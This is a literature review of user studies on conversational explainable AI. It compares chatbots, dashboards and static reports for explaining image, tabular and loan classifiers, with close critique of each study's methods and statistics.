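Still, choosing questions could be more valuable with text, because a full report would be longer. The income classifier's report only had to cover a limited number of attributes. A report on a 100-word paragraph would need at least 100 entries to show what would happen if any single word changed, and few people would read them all. In a dialogue, they could ask about just the two or three words they were unsure of. Arora and colleagues' editing screen let people do this with hotel reviews, and they still didn't learn to predict the classifier well, but the study didn't compare the screen with a full report.

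### The group's later work

One follow-up is about typed conversation. Mindlin and Cimiano (2025), in *Dialogue-Based XAI Approaches*, look at designs ranging from static explanations to free-form chat. The menu of clickable questions falls between the two.

In the 2024 experiment, everyone who clicked on the same question about the same person got the same answer. Other work aims to adapt explanations to what each user has understood. *Towards Co-Constructed Explanations* (Mindlin, Booshehri and Cimiano, 2025) proposes a system in which several software agents work together to do this. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel and colleagues, 2025) tested people's understanding before and after they talked to a language model. In one condition, the model had instructions to build the explanation together with the user. But throughout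 the study the model explained a topic, not a classifier's predictions, so the results do not show whether adaptation improves simulation accuracy.

The second phase of the research project behind the income experiment runs from January 2026 to June 2029. The project description, Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2*, cites an experimental evaluation, presumably the one from 2024, as showing that dialogue improves understanding compared with static explanations. It does not mention that participants clicked on ready-made questions or that the model used tabular data. The project will now develop a system that monitors users' understanding and adapts to it, with a focus on predictive policing, where police forces use models to forecast crime. To test whether adapting helps, the project will need to compare this system with a dialogue that doesn't adapt, because choosing their own questions may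 be enough to help people do better than they would with a static report.

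## Chatbots added to an explanation the user can already see

In the income experiment, people who used the dialogue saw only the explanations they clicked on. A developer could instead show the whole explanation and add a chatbot that answers questions about it. Two research groups have tested this arrangement, and a third compared a chatbot with a dashboard with a separate tab for each kind of explanation. All three worked with image classifiers or tabular models, not text, and none measured how accurately people predicted the model's output. But each had a comparison group without a chatbot, which InterroLang's guessing study lacked.

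### Choosing the best of three image classifiers

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, recruited 120 students and staff from a university in Singapore, none of whom had been involved in research on explanations. The models being explained were three neural networks that name the object in a photograph: Swin Transformer (right 84.1% of the time), VGG-16 (71.6%) and AlexNet (56.5%). Half of the participants saw explanations from LIME, which outlines the most important parts of the picture, and the other half from Grad-CAM, which lays a heatmap over it. Both methods are feature attributions that apply to patches of an image instead of words.

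Participants first took a model selection test with five photographs. All three networks gave each photograph the same label, but their explanations differed. Participants had to choose the network that would be most accurate on new pictures, and had a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. For a photograph of a Siamese cat, the right choice was the network whose explanation highlighted both the head and the body, because a network that uses several features can still identify the cat if one is hidden. Another network's explanation included the background, which is irrelevant to the breed.

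Half of the participants then used a chat window to discuss the explanation of a different picture with a human expert, whom they believed to be a chatbot. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, reading the same material without a chat window. Everybody then repeated the test and a questionnaire.

Model selection doesn't test whether participants can predict a model's output, because all three networks label the photograph "Siamese cat". A high score shows that participants can recognise a sensible explanation, but not that they know how AlexNet would label the next picture. The test also works only if the more accurate network has the more sensible explanation. This is not always the case, so Zhang and colleagues chose photographs where it was.

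*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives a reason for not asking people to predict labels. People can easily recognise the object in a photograph without an explanation, and highlighting parts of the picture is unlikely to help those who can't. But AlexNet is wrong on 43.5% of pictures, so somebody who always named the right object would mispredict its label that often. Predicting which wrong label AlexNet gives would be hard, but participants could choose from a short list of plausible ones.

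### What the conversations changed

For the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues replaced the human expert with a chatbot called EMCEE. They started with LLaVA-1.5, a general model that handles images and text, and had it write 2,000 practice conversations about explanations. A separate program removed answers it classified as false, and the researchers trained the model on the rest. They repeated this process five times.

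Sixty people took part, in three groups of 20. One group talked to EMCEE, another to the original LLaVA-1.5, and the third read the explanations for 15 minutes. The study used four attribution methods (LIME, Grad-CAM, SHAP and integrated gradients), with only five people per method in each group.

The table shows scores before and after the conversation or reading, averaged over the attribution methods. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their understanding of the explanations, their acceptance and their trust. Acceptance combines ratings of how useful the explanations were, how easy they were to use, and whether participants intended to use them in future.

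| Group | Model selection | Understanding | Acceptance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: human expert | 60% → 73% | 4.1 → 5.4 | 5.1 → 5.8 | 4.3 → 5.1 |
| 2023: reading | 59% → 60% | 4.3 → 4.5 | 5.3 → 5.1 | 4.3 → 4.4 |
| 2025: EMCEE | 46% → 67% | 3.9 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 5.7 | 4.1 → 5.0 |
| 2025: LLaVA-1.5 | 46% → 54% | 3.9 → 4.7 | 4.8 → 5.2 | 4.1 → 4.4 |
| 2025: reading | 45% → 47% | 4.2 → 4.1 | 4.8 → 4.6 | 4.1 → 4.1 |

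In 2023, people who talked to the expert improved at model selection by about 12 points more than those who only read. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 19 points. This is good evidence that the conversations helped, although 12 points is only 0.6 of a question on a five-question test. Reading for another 15 minutes barely helped and made people slightly less willing to use the explanations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people became frustrated trying to understand the explanations alone.

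By the same calculation for 2025, EMCEE was 19 points ahead of reading (interval 7 to 31). LLaVA-1.5 was 6 points ahead (interval −6 to +18), so its advantage could easily be chance. Yet people's ratings of how well they understood the explanations rose by 0.85 points more after talking to LLaVA-1.5 than after reading (interval 0.2 to 1.5).

LLaVA-1.5 apparently made people feel better informed even though many of its answers were false, which is a little worrying. Three annotators checked 30 answers from each chatbot, and on average they judged 72% of LLaVA-1.5's answers factually correct, compared with 83% of EMCEE's. LLaVA-1.5 may also have improved people's choices, but 20 people per group are too few to tell.

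In the 2023 study, people's ratings of their own understanding were also a poor guide to their performance. Before any conversation, they chose the right network about 81% of the time with Grad-CAM and 37% with LIME, barely better than guessing. But they rated their understanding of the two methods about equally, at just over 4 out of 7.

The 2025 paper reports the wrong test statistic for the difference in trust between groups. The reported value, F(1, 116) = 43.7, is identical to the one in the 2023 paper, and its degrees of freedom fit a study of 120 people, not 60. Recalculating it from the group averages and another reported statistic gives about 15.7, which is still far larger than chance would plausibly produce, so the conclusion stands. The measure covered trust in the explanation method, not in the network. Since the researchers had picked examples with reasonable explanations, greater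 trust was probably justified. Neither study showed whether a conversation would also make people trust a misleading explanation.

### What people asked the expert

The 60 participants who talked to the expert asked 397 questions.

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| What explanation methods are | 95 |
| How explanation methods work | 91 |
| Basic ideas in machine learning | 85 |
| Uses, accuracy and limits of models | 68 |
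| Requests for other explanations | 42 |
| How to read the diagram | 16 |

Only about one question in ten was a request for another explanation, which is what InterroLang and the income experiment offered. Most of the others could have come up in an introductory class. Several people thought that the Grad-CAM heatmap showed heat coming off the animals, and one wanted to confirm that the system didn't need a heat sensor. Others thought that LIME was part of the classifier. Nobody with such a misunderstanding can use the explanation to predict a model, and an expert can correct it in a sentence. (*Explanation Navigator* is a chatbot built to correct misreadings of explanations.)

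The reading group never received these answers, so the expert may have helped because of the information in them rather than the conversation. A page with the sentence "the colours show importance, not temperature" might have worked just as well. Zhang and colleagues object that experts can't foresee what will confuse a beginner, and the questions often surprised them. But they have now collected 397 questions and could use them to write such a page. A group that read it would be a much fairer comparison.

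### A chatbot against written questions and answers

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, by Kruschel and colleagues, includes this kind of comparison group. The model being explained uses tabular data, such as the weather, season and time of day, to forecast how many bikes people will rent in an hour. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so plots of these contributions show how it actually works. The researchers deliberately weakened the model by training it on only part of the data. This raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and produced some implausible patterns, such as forecasts of more rentals in strong wind.

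The 42 participants had worked in roles that involve making decisions. All saw the model's forecasts and the plots. One group could also ask questions of a chatbot that was based on an OpenAI language model and could look things up in the forecasting model. The other group could consult written questions and answers about interpreting the plots, which covered common questions from a pretest and the topics the chatbot was meant to handle.

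The experiment had three parts.

1. Participants made forecasts for 16 cases, half of which the model predicted well and half badly. After each one, they received feedback on their own accuracy and the model's.
2. They made forecasts for new cases, this time without feedback or help. The more accurate they were, the larger their bonus.
3. They answered eight multiple-choice questions about how the model behaves and eight about where it makes large errors.

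Without help in the last two parts, the chatbot group could not simply ask for the answers.

| Measure | Chatbot | Written answers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model understanding | 0.50 | 0.47 | +0.03 (−0.09 to +0.15) |
| Error identification | 0.34 | 0.31 | +0.03 (−0.07 to +0.13) |
| Prediction error, in rentals | 100.73 | 97.87 | +2.86 (−10 to +15) |

The first two rows give the share of correct answers, where guessing would score 0.20 and 0.17. In the third row, lower is better. The intervals are calculated from the reported test statistics. The chatbot group did slightly better on the questions and slightly worse on the forecasts, but none of the differences is clear.

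The study had no group without help, so the chatbot and the written answers may both have helped, or neither may have. Kruschel and colleagues report that participants made only modest use of the help. In the full study, they plan to include a group without help and use a model that is harder to understand from its plots.

### Would a larger sample have changed the result?

Kruschel and colleagues write that, because the observed effect was small, they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially. This would be reasonable if the observed difference were close to the true one, but 42 people can't establish that. For two groups of $n$ people each, the smallest true difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

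$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

standard deviations. With 21 people per group this comes to 0.86, or about 0.9 after a correction for the small sample.

An effect of 0.9 standard deviations would be very large. The chatbot would have had to raise model understanding from 47% to about 65%, or reduce the average forecasting error by about 18 rentals. The average error across all participants was 99.31 rentals, only 21 lower than the model's 120.56.

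If scores in the income experiment followed a bell curve, the benefit of clickable questions was roughly 0.55 standard deviations. A study of 42 people would detect an effect of that size only about 40% of the time, so Kruschel and colleagues would probably have missed it even if their chatbot had been as helpful as the clickable questions. But their results make it unlikely that the chatbot had a very large advantage over written answers.

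### Why forecasting rentals is not simulation

The prediction error in this study is the distance between a participant's forecast and the true number of rentals, not between the forecast and the model's output. Suppose that on a windy afternoon the model forecasts 400 rentals and the true number is 250. A participant who knows that the model overestimates demand in strong wind might say 260, which is off by only 10. In a simulation task, where participants predict the model's output, the best answer would be 400.

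Somebody who predicted the model's output perfectly would have an average error of 120.56, the same as the model's and worse than the average participant's. A person could also do very well without knowing anything about the model, given a good sense of when people cycle. The forecasts therefore measure whether people can improve on a flawed model, which is useful to know but different from whether they can predict its output.

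The model understanding questions came closer to testing simulation. Their correct answers depended on what the model does, so general knowledge about cycling would sometimes lead to a wrong answer. But each question covered only part of the model's behaviour, such as how one feature contributes to the forecast. As the hotel-review study found, knowing such parts does not necessarily help people predict the output.

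### Loan decisions and overreliance

Many people use a model at work to make good decisions rather than to predict its output. They risk overreliance, which is following the model's advice when it is wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) studied overreliance in 306 people, most of whom had no background in machine learning. Each person judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. A tabular classifier also gave a prediction for each applicant, based on 11 features such as income and credit history. The researchers chose the applicants so that the classifier was right about seven of them.

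Participants first decided on each applicant by themselves, then saw the classifier's prediction and could change their decision. Switching from a correct approval to a rejection after the classifier wrongly rejected the applicant counted as overreliance.

A control group saw the prediction without an explanation. A second group had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions, counterfactual examples and a what-if tool. Three more groups got the same kinds of explanation through chat. In one version, users clicked on prepared questions. Another also steered them towards the features they had named as important in their first decision. The third version used GPT-4 and let users type anything.

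| Group | Average time | Correct final decisions | Switched from wrong to right | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 min | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 min | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Clickable chat | 52 min | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Steered chat | 45 min | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 62 min | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The last two columns cover only cases where the participant and the classifier initially disagreed. "Switched from wrong to right" is the share of initially wrong answers that participants corrected when the classifier was right. The last column is the share of initially right answers that participants kept when the classifier was wrong, so a low figure means overreliance.

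People who saw explanations, in either a dashboard or a chat, gave up right answers much more often than the control group. People using the GPT-4 chat kept significantly fewer of their right answers than those using the dashboard (11% against 29%). The other two chats did not differ clearly from the dashboard. No group was clearly more accurate than another, and all scored below the 70% they would have reached by accepting every prediction.

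The overreliance figures rest on few cases per person, because the classifier was wrong on only three applicants and a case counted only if the participant's initial decision was right. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, so its participants may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have prevented. Still, the gap is large. Participants with the GPT-4 chatbot also made no better decisions than those with the dashboard, despite spending more than an hour on the study compared with about half an hour.

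### Did the chat improve understanding?

The results of He and colleagues do not support the claim in their abstract that the conversational interface can lead to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ clearly between the dashboard and the two chats with buttons. On one of three trust scales, which covers how understandable and predictable the system seems, the dashboard group and both of these chat groups scored higher than the control group, but the chat groups did not score clearly higher than the dashboard group. Scores on the other two scales did not differ clearly between groups.

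The study also used a more objective measure, comparing the three features participants said had most influenced their decision with those SHAP ranked highest for the classifier. The GPT-4 group's choices matched SHAP's ranking significantly less well than those of the dashboard group and both other chat groups.

This measure doesn't test simulation either. It is based on what mattered to the participant, not to the classifier, so someone who understood the classifier perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly. But disagreement probably doesn't explain the GPT-4 result, because that group's final decisions matched the classifier's 89% of the time. More likely, many of these participants accepted the classifier's predictions without learning which features produced them.

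The questions people chose may have contributed. People using the GPT-4 chat asked how a feature affects predictions in general 3.6 times on average, compared with 13.5 and 14.1 times in the two button chats. They asked more about the individual applicant, and some asked the chatbot to judge whether the applicant was creditworthy. They may therefore have learned less that they could use on the next application. But the chats' design may explain the difference in questions, because the button chats listed questions in a fixed order and the GPT-4 chat shuffled its suggestions.

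Participants who said that the explanations had improved their understanding of the important features were no more accurate than others (r = 0.05), but they were less likely to keep a right answer when the classifier was wrong (r = −0.29). He et al. attribute this overreliance to an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands how something works. The correlations fit that account, but they may also reflect prior trust in machines, which could lead people both to give higher ratings and to follow advice more readily.

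### How later papers use the loan study

Kruschel and colleagues cite the loan study, along with two others, as early evidence that conversation leads to "higher objective understanding and trust than static interfaces". They also cite the loan study alone for greater satisfaction and less time spent finding information. But the only clear difference in objective understanding in that study went against the GPT-4 chat. Chat users spent 11 to 28 minutes longer than dashboard users, and their ratings of the explanations and of their own engagement were not clearly higher. Elsewhere, Kruschel and colleagues correctly cite the study for the risk that fluent language models undermine understanding. Their favourable account of the study probably comes from the abstract.

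*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 57 people judged 20 security alerts about cyberattacks on drones with no explanation, a dashboard or a chatbot. The chatbot group reportedly kept the fewest correct answers when given wrong advice. However, the results table has the same five test statistics as the loan study, the same 15 standard deviations, and 13 of the same 15 averages. A different task with less than a fifth as many participants could not realistically produce so many identical figures. Unless the researchers can explain the match, the paper should not count as further evidence of overreliance.

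*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compares a chatbot with a dashboard. Five people with healthcare backgrounds used both to examine a tabular model that predicts heart disease. Like InterroLang, the chatbot reports results through fixed templates and never passes them to its language model.

Participants found the chatbot easier to start using than the dashboard and clearer about which patient an answer referred to. They liked that the dashboard showed facts about one patient and the whole model together. Five people are too few to show which interface leads to better answers, but all three who gave interviews wanted a single tool that combined the two.

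## Does the quality of the conversation matter? TalkToModel, SimXAI and Explanation Navigator

If a chatbot does no better than a page of explanations, conversation may not help, or that chatbot may be poor. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* gave everyone the same plots and found no clear difference between a chatbot and written answers, but it tested only one chatbot. One way to tell which reason applies is to keep the explanations and replace the conversation, as *SimXAI* did with TalkToModel, the system that Feldhus and colleagues adapted to build InterroLang. The user studies in this section all involve tabular models, not text classifiers.

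### How TalkToModel answers a question

People can ask TalkToModel about a classifier that uses tabular data, such as one that predicts diabetes from glucose level, age and body mass index. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system turns a typed question into an operation.

1. Before the first conversation, the system fills 687 question templates with the dataset's own feature names and values. This produces 20,000 to 40,000 practice questions, each paired with a command.
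2. A language model learns from these pairs to translate questions into commands. A question about the three most important features for people over 35 becomes "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3".
3. As in InterroLang, the system runs the command and puts the results into prewritten sentences.

Some commands can refer to the previous question, so a user can ask about patients over 30 and then about "these people". On the diabetes data, the best parser produced exactly the right command for 76.8% of the questions that crowdworkers had reworded. This fell to 51.2% when a question needed a combination of operations that was missing from the practice questions.

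TalkToModel also tries to choose the most faithful attribution. It changes the features that each attribution ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's output moves:

$$\text{shift}(x, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m)\right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's predicted probability for patient $x$, $\epsilon_n$ is a small random change to every feature, and $m$ is 1 for the features to be changed and 0 for the rest. The average covers $N$ = 10,000 random changes. If glucose drives a prediction, changing it should shift the output more than changing an irrelevant feature. The system adds up the shifts for the top feature, the top two, and so on up to half of the features. It does this for SHAP and for four versions of LIME, then shows the user the attribution with the largest total.

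On a similar measure, the chosen attributions scored 0.107 on the diabetes data, compared with 0.083 for SHAP alone. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the system had selected the attributions by nearly the same standard.

### Faster answers than a dashboard

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular point-and-click tool with similar functions. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes classifier, five with each tool, and could choose "could not determine". The last row of the table is calculated from the other two rows, with "could not determine" counted as wrong.

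| | Healthcare: dashboard | Healthcare: TalkToModel | Trained: dashboard | Trained: TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Of the healthcare workers, 82% found TalkToModel easier to use and 73% said they would be more likely to use it in future. Only 7 of the 13 trained participants said they would be more likely to use it, although they had correctly answered every question they attempted with TalkToModel. One of them explained that they would almost always prefer to look at the data themselves.

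Many of the dashboard errors were probably navigation errors. The healthcare workers made 47% of their mistakes on two questions about the most important features for a single patient. To answer these, dashboard users had to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features. If they had always answered these two questions correctly, their accuracy would have been about 82%, still below TalkToModel's 91.8%. The tools may also have ranked the features differently, since TalkToModel chooses between LIME and SHAP for each patient, so a participant could have read the dashboard correctly and still been marked wrong.

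Participants could get the answers from the tool while taking the test. One question was "Is glucose more important than age for the model's predictions for data point 49?", which a participant could type into the chat almost unchanged. Another was what probability of diabetes the classifier would give if a certain patient's BMI fell by five. Without the chat, this would have been counterfactual simulation, but TalkToModel made the change and reported the result. The study therefore shows that people can look up facts about a classifier more easily by asking for them, but not whether they could predict an output they hadn't looked up.

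### The same explanations with a better conversation

SimXAI, which Feldhus and Wang also worked on, replaces TalkToModel's parser and prewritten sentences with one general-purpose language model. The model reads the question and the whole conversation, chooses one of 11 functions and fills in details such as the patient number. If a detail is missing, it asks the user. Ordinary software then calculates the result, and the language model puts it into words.

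The main aim was to handle follow-up questions better. In one example, a user asks TalkToModel what would happen if a patient's glucose level were 50, then asks, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel keeps glucose at 50, sets the patient's BMI to 105, and reports that the classifier now predicts diabetes. With SimXAI, the system sets glucose to 105 and correctly reports that the prediction is still no diabetes. The wrong reply does mention the BMI of 105, but a user who missed that would think the higher glucose level had changed the prediction.

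Thirty members of the public used both versions in random order and answered nine multiple-choice questions with each. The diabetes data, the classifier and the explanations were the same in both versions.

| Measure | TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of questions answered | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Turns per conversation | 12.4 | 10.0 |
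| Time in the chat | 7.4 min | 5.8 min |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |

The 33-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 41 points, calculated from the reported test statistic, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Turns per correct answer fell mostly because there were more correct answers. If conversations had stayed at 12.4 turns, the ratio would still have fallen to 1.64.

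Most participants (24 of 30) also preferred the new version, SimXAI. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated its ability to keep track of the conversation at 4.37, compared with 3.13 for TalkToModel. In other studies, ratings were a poor guide to how well people predicted a model's output. Ratings may be more reliable when people use a chatbot to look things up, because they can often see when it has failed to answer.

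The experiment doesn't show which part of the new conversation helped participants score higher. SimXAI changed both how the system interpreted questions and how it worded its replies, which participants found easier to understand (4.57 against 3.60).

The choice of questions probably favoured SimXAI too. Some were follow-ups such as "How about the glucose value of this patient?", which TalkToModel was known to handle badly. At least four of the nine questions were about the data rather than the classifier, such as how many features the data has or the highest recorded value of one of them. As in the earlier study, participants could get all the answers from the chat. The paper's title claims an increase in understanding, but the improvement was in people's ability to get information out of the system.

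TalkToModel users answered 59.0% of questions correctly here, while healthcare workers in the original study answered 91.8% correctly using the same system and diabetes data. Different participants and questions were enough to make the system look excellent in one study and poor in the other. The lower score also casts doubt on the original report that TalkToModel failed to resolve only 6 of more than 1,000 messages, because that count may have missed cases in which the system confidently answered a different question from the one asked.

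### A faithful reply about an unfaithful explanation

A language model that writes the replies can misreport the explanation tool's output. Suppose an attribution tool ranks glucose as the most important feature in a classifier's prediction for a patient, but the chatbot tells the user it was BMI. The reply is unfaithful to the tool. If the chatbot correctly reports glucose but the classifier actually relied on age, the reply is faithful to the tool, but the explanation is unfaithful to the classifier. Both errors give the user a false belief about the classifier, but a better chatbot can prevent only the first.

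*SimXAI* tested whether replies were faithful to the tool, using 71 questions about two other tasks. Replies matched the tool's output 93.6% of the time for a model that classifies sentiment and 91.5% for one that predicts heart rate. According to the paper, these figures do not measure whether the explanations are faithful to the models.

Even these small error rates add up over a conversation. If errors are independent, the chance that ten replies in a row all match the tool is only 41% to 52%. Some of the errors may be minor additions that would not mislead anyone, but users can't easily tell which replies to doubt.

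Templates, as in TalkToModel and InterroLang, mostly avoid this problem. But the language model in the chatbot tested by Barbu and colleagues isn't given the results, so it can't put them in simpler words or detect when the user has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

### Reading too much into a correct explanation

People can misunderstand an explanation even when it is faithful to the model and the chatbot reports it correctly. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people overconfidently drew conclusions that the explanations did not support. This was more likely when the explanations were easy to understand.

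*Explanation Navigator* looked at how these mistakes arise by interviewing nine people with no formal training in machine learning. The explained model was a neural network that scores applications for a higher credit card limit from 0 to 100, based on six features such as the number of loans and the share of payments made on time. An applicant called Alex had scored 31 and needed 50. Participants looked at three explanations of his score, one at a time:

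- a feature attribution, which showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the score;
- a counterfactual example, which showed the smallest changes that would produce a passing score;
- a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which showed how his score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

For each, participants had to say which features mattered most, whether a particular feature helped or hurt Alex, what would happen if that feature increased, and what he could change to reach 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

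Participants usually read what was on the page correctly. When the answer wasn't there, they rarely noticed and made one up from what they could see. Four of the nine assumed that a feature with a negative contribution needed to increase. But if scores are highest for people with a moderate number of loans, someone with too many would lose points and should have fewer. All nine tried to judge from the ICE curves which features had mattered most. One said the payment rate had "the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". A steep curve shows that other values would change the score a lot, but Alex's own value might be close to average and so have little effect on his score.

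Mistakes like these could make people worse at predicting a model. Someone who misreads a negative contribution this way will predict a higher score when the model gives a lower one. Some of Hase and Bansal's users may have made a similar mistake by reading too much into Anchor's rule about the word "bittersweet".

Access to more explanations did not reliably correct the mistakes. When participants saw all three on one dashboard, they often relied on a favourite and used the others to confirm what they already believed. One participant ranked the features from the ICE curves, then took a similar ranking in the attribution as proof that the curves could be read this way. Participants then used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation, but another participant still thought that the features in the counterfactual example must be the most important, even after seeing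 the attribution.

Nine interviews are too few to establish how common this is. Participants had also defended their first answers aloud before they saw the dashboard, which may have made them less willing to change their minds. Even so, the interviews point to a weakness in both static reports and dialogues, since a system can answer a follow-up question correctly without correcting the misunderstanding behind it.

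### How Explanation Navigator corrects a misreading

The researchers based their solution on studies of how people give up false beliefs. Corrections tend to work better when they include what is wrong, why it is wrong, and a correct alternative. If a user looking at Alex's ICE curves asks which feature mattered most, the system responds in four steps.

1. It works out what the user wants to know, which here is the importance of each feature for Alex's score.
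2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide this. Written notes tell the language model what each kind of explanation is for, how it works and what it can't show.
3. If there is a mismatch, it explains the relevant limit. The curves show how the score would respond to changes, so they cannot rank the features behind the current score.
4. It adds an explanation that does answer the question, in this case a feature attribution, and says why it is suitable.

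The ICE curves stay on the screen so that the user can compare the two. If the curves can answer the question, the system uses them. It gives only the limit that matters for the question, so the user doesn't have to find it in a full list.

The system still makes mistakes. When the researchers checked 100 questions from their later experiment, it had chosen a suitable tool for 83.

### The experiment with 316 people

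The researchers tested the system online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Half saw feature attributions and half saw ICE curves. Each half had three groups of 51 to 54 people. One group saw the explanation with a short note on what it shows. The second also used a restricted chatbot that stated the explanation's limits but never supplied another explanation. The third used the full Explanation Navigator.

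Participants first studied two sample applicants. Those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot but with the same type of explanation on the screen. They could answer four of the questions from the explanation. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants gave that response.

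| Support before the test | Feature attribution | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Compared with the short note, the full system raised the share of correct responses by 37 percentage points for attributions and 44 for ICE curves. Out of six such questions, people shown attributions answered about two correctly without a chatbot and four after using the full system. The 28.7% score is about what random guessing would produce.

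Accuracy on the four questions that the explanation could answer rose from 67.6% to 80.4% for attributions and by 13.4 points for ICE curves. It would have fallen if people had simply become suspicious and chosen "cannot tell" for everything.

Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. With four questions of one kind and six of the other, the attribution results imply overall accuracies of 44.3% with the note and 71.6% with the full system, but the paper reports 49.3% and 76.0%. The gain is about 27 points either way, so the error doesn't change the conclusion.

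The clearest comparison is between the two chatbots, whose users had the same instructions and spent about the same time on the study (an average of 15.7 and 16.2 minutes). Adding a suitable explanation to the statement of limits raised recognition by 16 points for attributions and 26 for ICE curves. No group had a chatbot that gave a suitable explanation without stating the limits, because the researchers ruled out that design based on the interviews. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the full system's benefit depended on stating the limits.

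The comparison with the short note is less fair. The chatbot groups were told in advance to identify what the explanation "can or cannot provide", and could click on suggested questions about its limits. The other group had no such instruction and finished in 10.1 minutes on average. A page listing the common misreadings might have helped them as much as the chatbot helped the others.

Participants' ratings barely reflected the problem. People with the full system misread the explanations much less often than the others, but did not rate them as clearly easier to understand. People whose chatbot only stated the limits rated the attributions as less detailed than people who had just the note did.

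This experiment did not measure simulation accuracy either, and its scoring sometimes conflicts with what a simulation test requires. One question was whether a higher payment rate would also raise other applicants' scores, and the correct answer was "cannot tell". In a simulation test, people have to make a prediction for a new case, and a trend seen in one applicant may be their best evidence. Learning the limits of an explanation should prevent some wrong predictions, but it could also make people ignore clues that are usually right.

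### What a poor dialogue does to a comparison

A typed dialogue can fail before the user sees an explanation, because the software must first parse what the user typed. A one-off explanation doesn't depend on that step. Poor parsing is therefore one possible reason when dialogue shows no advantage over a one-off explanation or a static report.

A made-up example shows how much the quality of the answers could matter. Suppose people predict a classifier's output correctly 60% of the time without explanations, 65% with a static report and 75% when a dialogue system answers their questions properly. If the system does so 92% of the time, and a failed answer is no better than no explanation, dialogue users will score about 74%, nine points more than readers of the report. If it answers properly only 59% of the time, they will score about 69%, and a study would need roughly five times as many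 people to detect the smaller lead. If the failed answers also mislead people, lowering their accuracy to 50% in those cases, the lead disappears.

In InterroLang's guessing study, participants could repeat a request that the system had misread, so the parsing errors they noticed would have led to extra turns more than to wrong guesses. Participants who don't know the system as well as its developers would probably notice fewer of these errors.

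In the income experiment by Mindlin and colleagues, people clicked on questions instead of typing them, so parsing errors could not affect the results. This may be one reason why dialogue did better there than in studies of typed chat, though those studies also differed in their tasks and measures. Researchers who want people to type should check how often the replies answered the question. They shouldn't simply drop the failed conversations from the results, because difficult questions fail more often, so the remaining users would have had an easier task.

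A system that always answers correctly may still not help people predict a model's output. The editing screen for hotel reviews had no parser that could misinterpret what users entered, yet there was no sign that people learned to predict the classifier by using it. More fluent conversation could also increase overreliance if people stop checking the answers.

Explanation Navigator suggests a more specific advantage for dialogue, which is that a user's question can reveal a misreading that would go unnoticed with a static report. To test whether this improves prediction, researchers could give one group the full system and another a static report that lists the limits of each explanation, then ask both groups to predict outputs they have not seen.

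## Language models that explain themselves, and simulated users

In most of the systems described so far, one model made the predictions and other software explained them. A large language model can do both, as in *LLMCheckup*. It can also answer questions about its rationale, so it could hold an explanation dialogue without a separate parser or attribution tool. But researchers have mostly tested these rationales as one-off explanations. In the 2026 experiments described here, a person or a program reads an explanation once and then guesses the model's output, and none of the experiments varies the number of turns. They are still relevant because a conversation with such a model would consist largely of similar rationales.

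A prediction test measures only whether such rationales help someone predict what the model will do next, so it can be used even though they may be unfaithful to what happened inside the model.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied counterfactual simulation to models' rationales for their own answers and called the measure counterfactual simulatability. Hong and Roth (2026) built on this test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*

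1. The starter question is whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The model answers no.
2. Its rationale is that Oscars and pins differ in purpose, shape and weight, and that the game would probably damage the Oscars.
3. The changed question is whether the Oscars could replace the pins if they had the size, shape and weight of standard pins.
4. The participant predicts the model's answer to the changed question, whatever the correct answer may be.
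5. The researchers compare this prediction with the answer the model actually gives.

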